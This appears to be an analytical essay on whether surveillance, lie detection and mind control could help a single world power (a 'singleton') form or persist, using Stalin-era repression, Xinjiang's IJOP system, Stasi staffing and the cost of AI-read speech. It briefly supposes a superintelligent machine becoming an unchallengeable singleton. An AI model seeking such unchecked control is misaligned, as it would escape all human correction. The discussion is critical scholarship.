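# Surveillance, Lie Detection and Mind Control as Aids to Centralised Control

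## What a singleton is and how to judge a technology that might bring one about

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), borrowing it from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. The agency's powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

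The definition requires both wide control and security against challengers. A council that taxed the whole planet would not qualify if a well-organised rebellion could overthrow it, nor would an unbeatable army that controlled only its own barracks. A world government on Earth would also not qualify if independent space colonies, or aliens within reach, could challenge it. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

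### Broader than world government

A world dictatorship is the obvious example of a singleton, but Bostrom also counts a democratic world republic. A superintelligent machine would be one too, if nobody could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would an "upload", a human mind copied into a computer and then enhanced, if it came to dominate the world.

Some possible singletons have no government. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, those cultures and their shared values would together make up one agency in Bostrom's loose sense. Or a moral code might spread because it tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people follow the code and can check who else does, holdouts gain by joining. Even without a government, this requires some monitoring, because the code fails if outsiders can pass for followers.

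A singleton need not be internally uniform. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, a mailing-list reply, had already said that the idea does not imply unity of mind and leaves open which goals the singleton pursues. One possible goal is to let everybody follow their own aims without coercion. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise stay almost invisible in daily life. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain from joint restraint but nobody can safely hold back alone.

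The variety of possible singletons limits what any single piece of evidence can show. Surveillance, lie detection and mind control most directly affect central control, which is one agency's power to find, deter or win over anyone who might challenge it. Central control is one possible basis for a singleton. Proof that cameras help a dictator would not show whether they make a singleton more likely overall, because other countries, alarmed by the cameras, might refuse an agreement that would have produced a democratic one.

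### Reasons to want one and reasons to expect one

Bostrom argues for a singleton on the grounds that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve some coordination problems. Arms races are costly even when no war follows, and future weapons could make them fatal. A race to colonise space could use up resources that everybody would have preferred to save, as the economist Robin Hanson argued using a 1998 model. One state or clique might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm or rob everybody else, whereas a singleton formed beforehand could share the gains more fairly. Competition might also push the evolution of intelligent life in a dreadful direction, which a singleton could prevent by changing what gets rewarded.

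However, a bad singleton would be harder to correct than a bad state. A bad state's neighbours may outcompete or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may filter in, and the sight of better-run countries may inspire reform. A singleton has nothing outside it, so none of these remedies exists. Bostrom adds that the drawbacks of extra layers of bureaucracy could outweigh the benefits of coordination, and that trying to create a singleton by force in a world where others are strong could itself be ruinous. A good singleton might maintain a variety of societies within it as insurance, but this helps only if the singleton stays good.

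The singleton hypothesis is the prediction that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, whether or not that would be desirable. Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" and set no date. Part of the argument extrapolates from the historical move from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international bodies. This seems the weakest part, since a long trend towards bigger units fits equally well with a world that settles down to three or four large powers. There are also more specific routes to a singleton. An agency that gained a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology could stop others from catching up. Or support for a common order could build as coordination problems worsen, perhaps after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations followed the world wars.

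Later work in international relations contains similar predictions. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, collected arguments that humanity will unite under global institutions able to settle disputes and end security competition between great powers. Some realists, who hold that states put survival first, think nuclear weapons make independence too dangerous to keep. Alexander Wendt, a constructivist, argues that people and states will struggle for recognition until a world state guarantees it to all, and guesses that this will take about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, institutions and democracy to integrate states until war between them becomes practically impossible. The realist John Mearsheimer, however, holds that states will not peacefully submit to institutions that serve the powerful, and that oceans prevent any one state from conquering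 the rest. Jebari and Adler answer the point about oceans by citing nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-endurance drones and cyber warfare, but do not address the point about institutions.

Much of this theory supports something weaker than a singleton. The realist Daniel Deudney wants control over nuclear weapons divided among several authorities, and a union of states on the European model may be unable to stop a member from leaving. As Jebari and Adler describe them, none of the three schools relies on lie detection or mind control, although the liberal school includes monitoring among the ways institutions sustain treaties. If these theorists are right, the technologies could speed up a process that would happen without them, or change the kind of order it produces.

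### Two claims about technology

Bostrom makes two brief claims about these technologies. The first is that mind control and improved surveillance, including reliable lie detection, might help a singleton form, as might communication technologies and artificial intelligence. Bostrom notes that cryptography might have the opposite effect. The second claim is that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges.

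The claim that a technology would help create a singleton needs different evidence from the claim that it would help preserve one. A power trying to form a singleton faces rivals with armies, and monitoring its own citizens does not disarm those rivals. Domestic control could help indirectly by letting a government mobilise for a long contest without fear of revolt. The technology could also help if it let rivals verify each other's promises. An existing singleton has only internal enemies, but its methods must keep working indefinitely against people who have had time to study them.

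A technology might help a power gain control but not keep it, or the reverse. A lie detector that worked very well for ten years, until people learned to beat it, might help a power win but be worthless for holding on afterwards. A slow method of shaping children's beliefs would be useless in a ten-year contest between great powers, but might matter enormously to a regime with centuries ahead of it.

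The permanence claim is also close to circular. If security technologies develop so that no internal challenge can emerge, then none can topple the singleton. The substantive question is whether any real technology could do that, which the paper does not examine.

### Four jobs

A technology could strengthen a central authority in four different ways, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. The most familiar way is to identify the people in a large population who are organising against the ruler, early enough to stop them.

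Checking the loyalty of the ruler's own agents may matter more. The political scientist Milan Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, separates the threat that a dictator faces from the masses from the threat posed by the allies and officers with whom the dictator shares power. Svolik's data cover authoritarian leaders who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. For 303 of them the manner of exit was clear:

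| How the leader lost power | Number |
|---|---|
| Removed by regime insiders | 205 |
| Popular uprising | 32 |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 |
| Assassination | 20 |
| Foreign intervention | 16 |

More than two-thirds of these rulers fell to people from the inner circle, the government or the security forces. Insiders also decide the outcome of many of the uprisings. When protests spread across Romania in December 1989, the army stopped using force against the crowds, and within three days Nicolae Ceaușescu was under arrest. Even a perfect list of the protesters' names would not have saved him once his soldiers had changed sides.

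These figures should be applied to a singleton with caution, for two reasons. First, a coup often replaces the ruler but leaves the system in place, as when Leonid Brezhnev took over from Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, so the fall of a leader need not be the fall of a singleton. Second, some rulers, whom Svolik calls established autocrats, have mastered their insiders without advanced technology. Their inner circles did not remove them: Stalin died of a stroke, Saddam Hussein fell to a foreign army, and Muammar Qaddafi fell to an uprising. Such rulers are rare, though, so a tool that made their position easy to reach would be a real change.

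Unlike surveillance and lie detection, mind control changes what people want. A ruler who can make citizens content, loyal or merely uninterested in politics has fewer opponents to find. Schooling, propaganda, a social media feed or a persuasive chatbot would serve the same purpose as the electrodes that the term suggests, if it worked well enough.

Last, a technology might let rival powers trust a common order. States that would all prefer to disarm may refuse because each suspects the others of cheating. A reliable way to check would remove that reason for refusing, and a singleton might then form by consent. This job is the only one of the four that deals directly with other states, so it is especially important for the formation claim.

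### Five questions

How well a technology does any of these jobs depends on its accuracy, its coverage, the money and staff it requires, how hard it is to evade, and how long its effect lasts.

A detector's accuracy depends on two error rates, the share of guilty people it misses and the share of innocent people it flags. A single figure like "90% accurate" can hide a very high rate of either error. The equivalent measures for persuasion are how far opinions move, in how many people, and whether they move in the direction the persuader intended.

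Coverage is the share of people, places and hours that the technology reaches. A method can work very well in a laboratory but matter little to a government if each use requires an expert, an expensive machine and a subject who sits still. Cost includes the labour of following up on the machine's results. Staff are also a risk to a dictator, because insiders are the people who most often remove dictators, and each additional security officer is another insider. A system that needs few operators would therefore be worth more to a ruler than the wages it saves.

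Evidence that a technology resists evasion is suspect when it comes from volunteers with nothing to lose, because the people a ruler most wants to catch have the strongest reasons to learn countermeasures. Duration covers both how quickly an effect fades in one person, as when a persuaded citizen drifts back, and how quickly it declines across a society as people adapt. A few good years may be enough for the formation claim, but the permanence claim needs all five answers to stay favourable indefinitely.

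### Base rates

A detector's accuracy rate can mislead even careful people, because when plotters are rare, most of the people it flags can be innocent. Suppose a government screens 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 are plotting against it, with a detector that is right 75% of the time for both plotters and innocent people. The detector catches 750 plotters and misses 250. It also flags a quarter of the 9,999,000 innocent people, or 2,499,750, so only about 0.03% of the people flagged, or one in 3,334, are plotters.

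The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. Let $b$ be the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait in question. Let $s$ be the share of true cases that the test flags, and $f$ the share of innocents that it flags by mistake. Then the chance that a flagged person is a true case is

$$P = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

In the example, $b$ is 0.0001, $s$ is 0.75 and $f$ is 0.25. The top of the fraction is tiny because plotters are rare, and the bottom is much larger because it includes all the innocent people who are flagged. A flagged person is about three times as likely to be a plotter as somebody picked at random, but the probability is still only about 3 in 10,000.

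Detectors have to be extremely accurate before most of the people they flag are guilty. If both rates rose to 99%, the government would catch 990 plotters along with 99,990 innocents, so under 1% of the people it flagged would be guilty. Both rates would have to reach 99.99% for half the people flagged to be guilty. The government could also combine several weak tests. If their errors were fully independent, it would take nine tests of the 75% kind for most people who failed all of them to be guilty, but only about 75 of the 1,000 plotters would fail all nine. Real tests tend to share their errors, since whatever makes an innocent person fail one test often makes that person fail another.

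The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked through the same problem for the American security agencies. It compared 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, with 10,000 security employees, of whom 10 were spies. It assumed the same test for both groups, one more accurate than field polygraphs are likely to be, so only the base rate differed. Depending on the threshold for failing, 83% to 98% of the suspects who failed would be guilty, but only 0.5% to 5% of the employees who failed would be spies.

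The appendix to that study, the National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, gives the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty person caught. These figures assume a threshold that catches 80% of the guilty. The accuracy index, A, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy, and the 75% detector above would score about 0.83.

| Base rate | A = 0.90 | A = 0.80 | A = 0.70 | A = 0.60 |
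|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 452 | 634 | 741 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 45 | 63 | 73 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Moving down a column changes the result far more than moving along a row. The National Research Council warned against taking the exact numbers literally, because they come from a simplified statistical model, but expected the orders of magnitude to hold for any credible alternative model. With A at 0.90 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a stricter threshold reduces the number of innocent people flagged for each spy caught from 208 to 20, but it misses 80% of the spies.

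### Why a ruler might screen people anyway

A democracy with working courts could hardly detain 2.5 million people to catch 750. But the detector is still useful to a secret police force, because it has narrowed the search for three-quarters of the plotters to one quarter of the population, and the police can concentrate their informers there. A ruler who does not mind punishing innocent people can skip the further investigation and punish everyone flagged.

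Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, built a model of such a ruler and compared it with Stalin's terror, using the archives of the Soviet secret police. In the model a share $\alpha$ of the population are enemies, and a revolt succeeds if their share exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The police label each person correctly, as enemy or not, with probability $\rho$. The share of real enemies among those labelled, $P$, is then the base-rate formula again, with $\alpha$ as the base rate, $\rho$ as the hit rate and $1-\rho$ as the false alarm rate. To bring the enemies down to the safe level, the dictator has to remove a share of the population equal to

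$$m^* = \frac{\alpha - \theta}{P - \theta}$$

In an invented example, 10% of the population are enemies, the safe level is 5%, and the police are right 75% of the time. Only a quarter of the people they label as enemies really are, so the dictator has to remove 25% of the population to reach the safe level. The dictator knows that most of the victims are innocent but removes them anyway to avoid being overthrown. If the police are right 95% of the time, the total falls to about 8% of the population, and most of the victims are real enemies. The published version, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011), concludes that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not enemies.

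The archives broadly fit the model proposed by Gregory and colleagues. In July 1937 the secret police chief Nikolai Ezhov issued an order that set limits for 65 regions, totalling 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison sentences, and invited local officials to ask for more. By the time the operation ended, there had been nearly 387,000 executions and more than 380,000 prison sentences. Officials working to this kind of quota have a number of people to punish before they have evidence against any particular person. Nobody can measure how many enemies Stalin really had, or how often the police were right, so Gregory and colleagues can show that the terror is consistent with their model but not that the model explains it.

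Their results imply that more accurate surveillance spares innocent people once a dictator has chosen repression, but also makes repression more attractive relative to holding elections, because the dictator can get the same safety with fewer deaths and fewer workers lost. Which effect is larger would depend on how many rulers are near the point of choosing between the two.

In a more recent case, police in Xinjiang, in western China, used a data-driven system called the Integrated Joint Operation Platform. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists obtained secret bulletins that guided its daily use. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, one bulletin recorded that the system flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in six days of June 2017. The authorities interned 15,683 of them (about 64%) in what they called education and training centres, and placed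 706 (about 3%) in criminal detention. The bulletin does not show how many of those flagged were a threat to the state, but a government that cared much about false positives would not have acted on such a list within a week.

A poor test may also deter people. The National Research Council suggested that a screening programme that catches few spies might still discourage some people from becoming spies, especially if nobody knows how strict it is. The Council had no measurement of this effect. False positives weaken deterrence. In the population example, a plotter has a 75% risk of being flagged and a loyal citizen a 25% risk, so loyalty protects people much less than it would with a good detector, and it would not protect them at all if the two risks were equal.

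Mistakes also harm a ruler who is indifferent to innocent people. Every false positive is a worker or soldier lost, and perhaps a family turned against the regime. The model of Gregory and colleagues takes the number of enemies as given, yet the history they recount suggests that repression can add to it. When Stalin forced peasants onto collective farms and began to deport the richer ones, the secret police counted 13,754 mass demonstrations in 1930 alone, with some 2.5 million participants. The seizure of farms probably angered people at least as much as the arrests. Even so, a ruler who punished 2.5 million people to remove 750 plotters might well end up with more plotters than before.

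The detector is much more useful to a ruler who screens insiders. If the same 75% detector is used on an inner circle of 400 officers and officials, 20 of whom are planning a coup, it flags 15 plotters and 95 loyal people. About 14% of those flagged are guilty, compared with 0.03% in the general population. A ruler can quietly transfer or dismiss 110 people, but not 2.5 million. The detector misses five plotters, who may still be enough to carry out a palace coup.

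## Surveillance: how it works, what it costs and how far it reaches

Those examples used an imaginary detector. A real surveillance system has to collect records, work out who each record is about, combine the records into files, pick out the suspicious files and send somebody to deal with the people in them. A mistake at one step carries over into the next, and some steps cost far more than others.

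The best-documented system of this kind is the Integrated Joint Operation Platform (IJOP), whose lists led to the internments in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes the phone app officials use to communicate with it. A Berlin security company took apart a version of the app from November 2017. The researchers could see what officials collect and check, but not how the central computers rank people, because they had no password and never connected to the platform's servers. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, adds evidence from a leaked copy of software that the Chinese firm Landasoft supplied for the platform and from interviews with 16 former Xinjiang police officers, officials and engineers.

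### Collecting the records

Much of the data comes from things people do anyway. IJOP tracks the location of phones, identity cards and vehicles across Xinjiang, and monitors electricity use and petrol station visits. ICIJ list further sources: checkpoints, street cameras with face recognition, parcel deliveries, spyware that police make some Uyghurs install on their phones, and "Wi-Fi sniffers", which pick up identifying signals from nearby devices.

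The rest of the work requires people. Officials visit homes and type in details such as the colour of a car or a resident's height to the centimetre. According to Kang, the authorities recruited nearly 100,000 officers to collect names, addresses, fingerprints and face scans door to door, and workers wired more than 7,000 police outposts, often only a few hundred metres apart.

### Putting a name to a face

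A SIM card, a number plate or an identity card carries a number that a computer can look up. A face has no number, so the software has to produce one. It finds the face in the picture, straightens and scales it, and passes it through a neural network that turns it into a list of several hundred numbers, called a vector. Engineers train the network on many photographs until two pictures of one person give vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and pictures of different people give vectors that point in different directions. The usual measure of closeness between two faces $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

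$$s(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The score $s$ equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and is near 0 when they have nothing in common. The system reports a match whenever $s$ exceeds a threshold that the operator sets. Bad light, age or a turned head lowers the score for two images of the same person, while images of two sisters may score highly. With a higher threshold, the system therefore mistakes fewer strangers for a wanted person but misses more wanted people.

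The size of the search matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. A phone checking whether a face is its owner's makes one comparison, so it almost never lets a stranger in. Police who compare 100,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,000 people make 100 million comparisons and should expect about 100 false matches. If ten people on the list walked past and the system recognised nine of them, only about 8% of its alerts would be right. This is the base-rate problem again, even before considering whether the people on the list are dangerous.

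Performance on the street is harder to establish. A former Xinjiang officer told Kang that the cameras often misidentified people, which the officer discovered by checking their identity cards. The officer gave no error rate. In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live face recognition. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six AI systems in six countries, cites University of Essex auditors who found that operators have wide freedom to decide what use is proportionate.

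### Joining the records

Data fusion turns scattered records into a profile. Xinjiang's police had many unconnected databases in 2009. After deadly riots that July, officials concluded that the police had missed the warning signs. Three engineers who worked for the regional government at the time told Kang that officials set out to combine data from banks, railways and phone companies in one central database, and wanted complete information on suspicious people and their relatives going back three generations.

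China has an advantage in linking records because so many services there require a national identity number. Joining tables is routine when they all contain the same number. Without a shared number, a government has to match names, addresses and phone numbers, and some records end up in the wrong person's file.

Fusion also makes weak evidence more useful. A face search that returns 20 possible names becomes much more informative if only one of those people had a phone near the camera. Fusion also exposes gaps and mismatches in the data. Human Rights Watch found that IJOP treats it as suspicious when a phone, identity card or vehicle goes "off-grid", or when someone other than the registered owner is using a phone.

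### Choosing suspects

Most of the known triggers are mundane. IJOP flags people who use more electricity than normal or leave their registered area without police permission. Its app labels 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks (VPNs). Officers also have to investigate the relatives of people who have obtained a new phone number. Landasoft's software added tags such as "went on pilgrimage" and "studied abroad". In Kang's account, administrators often scored people out of 100 and deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur.

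Experts disagree about how sophisticated the system is. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who helped authenticate the leaked bulletins, described IJOP to ICIJ as a machine-learning platform that replaces human judgement with artificial intelligence. Sania and colleagues conclude that advanced computer vision gathers the data, but simple rules determine who goes to a camp. The evidence outsiders have seen fits the second description better, since a clerk could deduct points for a beard by hand. However, ICIJ still did not know what algorithm compiled the 2017 lists, so a more sophisticated stage may exist.

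Rules like these are a very poor way to find plotters. Most adults are between 15 and 55, and Human Rights Watch found that many of the flagged behaviours, perhaps most, have no clear relationship to terrorism or extremism. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst of Chinese surveillance, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness is deliberate, because people who cannot tell when they are safe are afraid all the time. Nureli Abliz, one of the engineers, told Kang that officials would rather seize thousands of innocent people than let one criminal go. His explanation is simpler because it doesn't assume that officials meant to spread fear, only that they were indifferent to false positives, as Gregory and colleagues assume in their model.

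### What the police do next

The app assigns officers to investigate the people on the list and gives the officers forms for their reports. The authorities then act according to how threatening they think each person is. They send some people to prisons or camps. They confine others to their homes or home districts, and checkpoints stop those who stray. They bar others from public places or from leaving China.

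Officially, humans still make the final decision. Human Rights Watch said, in a statement republished by the free-expression network IFEX, that IJOP had apparently flagged more than 2,000 people on a leaked list from Aksu prefecture, and that officials then evaluated them before sending them to camps. Such a review could catch the system's mistakes, but according to Abliz, superiors told officers that computers cannot lie. Kang describes the case of Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist whom IJOP flagged for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss assumed it was an error until he found her name in the system, and then told her she would end up in the camps. Meanwhile, Landasoft's engineers were rushing to fix a bug so that hundreds of people wrongly rated high-risk could go free.

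Even so, police had not detained thousands of the people flagged on the lists, for reasons given in the June 2017 bulletin that reported the mass internments. Police could not find some of them, and others had died but somebody else was still using their identity cards. The bulletin describes students and government officials as "difficult to handle".

Surveillance can also reach a ruler's own agents, which matters for the threat from insiders. The app scores officials on how well they perform their tasks, and Kang describes a young policeman who had forced many people into the camps. The system then flagged him too, and his colleagues came to arrest him. But all the known cases involve junior people, and a coup usually requires generals or ministers, who may be able to switch the system off.

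### The labour of watching

For most of history, surveillance needed people to listen to tapes, read letters and write reports. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, took this kind of surveillance about as far as any state has. The BStU, the German agency that kept the Stasi's files, gives the size of its staff in 1988, and DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the number of informers in 1989, when the country had 16 million people.

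| | Number | Inhabitants for each |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 91,015 | 176 |
| Informers | 189,000 | 85 |
| Both together | 280,015 | 57 |

Even this organisation could examine only a small part of what people said. An adult speaks roughly 16,000 words a day, which take about 64 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Someone reading transcripts for eight hours a day could keep up with seven or eight people. If all 91,015 employees had done only this every day of the year, they would have covered about 680,000 people, or 4% of the population.

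Informers were a way around this limit, because they listened as part of ordinary life and passed on only what seemed important. But informers can lie, settle scores or change their minds. The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs found that their main motive was political ideology, according to DW's report on his study. A regime that relies on believers to inform on everyone else may therefore lose informers just when belief fades.

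Surveillance in Xinjiang still required many people, even with cameras and databases. The 100,000 or so new officers amount to one for every 130 of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, or about one for every 250 inhabitants of any ethnicity. The first ratio is higher than that of the Stasi's full-time staff to East Germany's population. Neither ratio includes the police who were already there.

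### The price of reading everything

Language models reduce the cost of reading large amounts of text. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and English averages about four tokens for every three words. A person who produces 16,000 words a day produces 5.8 million a year, or nearly 8 million tokens. A model priced at $1 per million tokens could process all of them for about $8.

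Actual prices range widely on either side of that figure. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 at $1.25 per million input tokens, or about $10 for a year of one person's speech, and its smallest version at $0.05, or about 40 cents. A human would need about 390 hours to read the same text, which would cost nearly $2,000 even at $5 an hour. At $8 per person, reading everything said in a year would cost $128 million for a country with East Germany's population and about $11 billion for China.

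This sum covers only reading. It assumes somebody has already recorded and transcribed the speech, and recording it would require a microphone near every person. Messages and posts are much easier because they are digital from the start. The sum also leaves out storage, the model's written output, and everything the police do afterwards.

Enforcement can cost far more than reading what people say. Kang follows the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province who have spent 16 years contesting the seizure of their land. More than a dozen cameras surround their house, and the government receives their train bookings, purchases, calls and messages. Men have seized them on most of their attempts to petition in Beijing. According to a charge sheet, stopping their petitions cost about $37,000, enough to read the speech of about 4,600 people for a year. At that price, stopping 16,000 such families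 from petitioning would cost $592 million, more than four times the cost of reading the speech of everyone in East Germany.

A quick check on a suspect takes far less staff time than years of guarding. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of 16 million people in a year, and an officer spent one working day on each, about 700 officers could check them all. The Stasi had 130 times as many staff. A police state could therefore handle this many false positives, so long as most cases ended with a visit and only a few required long-term guarding.

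It is harder to estimate how often the model would be right. Some evidence comes from censorship, where China already relies heavily on AI. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that automated systems scan huge volumes of posts and delete banned material within seconds. But more than 100 job advertisements for censors showed that companies still want people to supply cultural and political judgement, though Ryan and colleagues expect that dependence to shrink. DeepSeek and most other commercial models also handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for this work, because small language groups offer little profit. The Chinese state is therefore paying for its own models and is already testing some of them on text, audio and video.

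In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the journalist James Ball (2026) argues that AI's ability to read collected messages cheaply removes the main protection people used to have. He recalls that when Edward Snowden exposed mass collection by America's National Security Agency, the agency could point to only one success, a case involving an $8,500 donation to the Somali militant group al-Shabab. Ball attributes this to the agency gathering more than it could analyse. That is probably part of the explanation, but plots are also rare, and if there was little to find, the agency would not have found much more even by analysing everything.

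### China since the first leaks

The detailed evidence on IJOP dates mostly from 2017 and 2018. Sania and colleagues count it among the systems still gaining users or territory. Liu Yuliang, a civil servant, left Xinjiang for his home town in eastern China and noticed new cameras and checkpoints there. He told Kang that every Chinese city is copying the Xinjiang model, though this is only one man's impression. Human Rights Watch claimed only that police elsewhere in China were planning and building systems with the same basic design, though Xinjiang's were especially intrusive.

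Newer evidence comes from *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the Washington research group C4ADS that traced surveillance contracts in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It drew on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). In all four regions the main buyers are police bureaus, which are acquiring AI systems that recognise people by their bodies or faces. The finding for Inner Mongolia is surprising because its people are not among the "Five Poisons", the Communist Party's list of groups it regards as existential threats. The contracts are good evidence that police wanted these tools and paid for them, but not that the tools work.

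Analysts cited by Kang say China now has about one camera for every two people, and more cameras than the rest of the world combined. The authorities still limit the most intensive treatment to a small share of the country's 1.4 billion people. They put an estimated minimum of 55,000 to 110,000 people under residential surveillance in the past decade, based on official statistics, although they restrict the travel of far more people in Xinjiang and Tibet. The Xinjiang government says it uses the technology against terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnic group.

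### How many countries have the tools

The widest count is the *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* by Steven Feldstein, a political scientist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Feldstein (2022) searched public sources from 2012 to 2022 on 179 countries and found AI surveillance of public life in 97 of them.

| Type of tool | Countries |
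|---|---|
| Face recognition in public places | 78 |
| Smart policing, such as crime prediction | 69 |
| Smart or safe cities, with networks of sensors | 64 |
| Social media surveillance | 38 |

Feldstein (2022), in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, classed 52 of the 97 countries as liberal or electoral democracies. That share may partly reflect openness, since a free press and public tenders make purchases easier to find.

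The index records whether a country has a type of tool, so a city with a trial of 20 cameras and a state that watches every street can both count as users of face recognition. It omits private systems and automated border gates, and does not separate legitimate from illegitimate uses. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, the page for an earlier edition, places many uses in a "murky middle ground" between lawful policing and abuse. The data are more than four years old and predate the spread of capable language models.

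Buying surveillance equipment does not guarantee results. Lahore in Pakistan installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province rose or stayed flat over the next several years. A smart city project in Kenya had barely begun after 13 years. People Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment "security theater". These are mostly failures of crime control or basic administration, and a system that fails to reduce crime might still help to identify protesters.

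Moscow introduced a face recognition system called Sfera to let metro passengers pay without a ticket. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 it had also led to the detention of 141 residents for taking part in protests. Police also arrested past protesters ahead of major holidays, before anyone had planned a demonstration. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts security and law enforcement agencies from its restrictions.

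### The United States

American surveillance data has many owners. The company Flock Safety has number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and the businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens who use them own the recordings. Sania and colleagues found that informal sharing with the police lets federal agencies get around state laws on plate data. Police officers have to log a reason for each search, but many enter reasons so vague that audits are useless. Scattered ownership makes it harder for one official to control everything, but it also means that no single decision can shut the network down.

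Federal intelligence agencies also buy large amounts of commercially available information about people, as a panel advising the Director of National Intelligence confirmed in a report declassified in 2023. In March 2025 the president signed an executive order directing federal agencies to share their unclassified records more freely with one another. These are steps towards data fusion, but neither shows that officials hold a combined file on every American.

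Ball describes how such a file might be used against protesters. Federal agencies match anonymous accounts to purchased data, identify the organisers and load their faces into recognition systems, while FBI bots infiltrate their chat groups. Ball presents this as a near-future hypothetical but says all the technology for it exists and is widely used. That is plausible for each component, but the scenario also requires the components to work together in real time across rival agencies. This took the authorities in Xinjiang years, even with a common identity number and no courts to stop them.

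In early 2025 American officials were reportedly using AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and find grounds for revoking their visas. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the London campaign group Privacy International, cites this as part of a wider growth in data collection for immigration policing. Visa holders are an easy group to start with because the government already has their names and can expel them with less legal process than citizens would receive.

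### Intelligence agencies

Outsiders know least about the most capable users, the intelligence agencies. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 said publicly that their agencies use AI to summarise material, generate ideas and pick out important information from large amounts of data. In July 2025 the British government allocated a further £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in technology for national security. Privacy International infers from such statements, leaks and procurement notices that agencies can probably also analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The inference is reasonable because commercial software does similar things, but outsiders cannot tell how widely or accurately the agencies do them.

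Privacy International's longer survey, *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026), covers face recognition, phone data extraction, spyware and social media monitoring. Its face recognition cases come from Brazil, Britain, Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and its spyware cases from countries including Egypt, Mexico, Poland and the United States. Campaigners chose these cases because they found them alarming, so the survey is better evidence of how varied surveillance is than of how common it is.

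### Accuracy, coverage, cost, evasion and duration

Surveillance identifies people and tracks their movements much more accurately than it detects their intentions. A ruler may find it hard to improve the detection of intentions, because that requires knowing which past suspects were really guilty. When police make detainees sign confessions, as an officer did with Qabylqai, the records show every false positive as a correct detection.

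In a state that requires real names, surveillance covers nearly all phones, payments and travel, but far from all private conversation. Most of the 97 countries in Feldstein's index probably have separate tools rather than an integrated system like IJOP. The technology doesn't prevent them from connecting these tools, so the main constraints are money, skill, law and political will.

Reading private communications has become cheap enough that a middling state could afford to do it for its whole population. Collecting information at the door and sending police to act on it still take many people, each of whom could turn against the ruler. A government could therefore drastically cut its staff of readers and listeners but would still depend on the officers who make arrests.

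It is easy to evade one sensor but hard to evade a joined-up system, because leaving a phone at home or switching to an encrypted app can attract attention. Some people in Xinjiang managed it for a while by using the identity cards of the dead. The more forms of evasion a system flags, the more false positives it produces, because innocent people also lose phones and borrow cars. Encryption and legal limits could restrict what the state collects.

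Unlike most means of control, records can gain value with age. A government that stores today's calls can search them again in ten years with a better model, looking for acts it has since made illegal. The equipment needs constant upkeep, and Kang found that Chinese police still pay to maintain American servers and software. This dependence once gave foreign governments some leverage, but Kondi concludes that China's growing domestic industry increasingly limits it, and a singleton would have no foreign suppliers. Whether such extensive surveillance keeps a ruler in power longer depends on how citizens and soldiers respond.

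## Surveillance: whether it keeps rulers in power

Surveillance could protect a ruler from the public in three ways. Police who read messages and follow phones can arrest the organisers of a protest before it starts. People who expect the police to identify them at a protest may stay at home. A ruler who knows which citizens are dangerous can arrest those few instead of punishing or paying off everyone.

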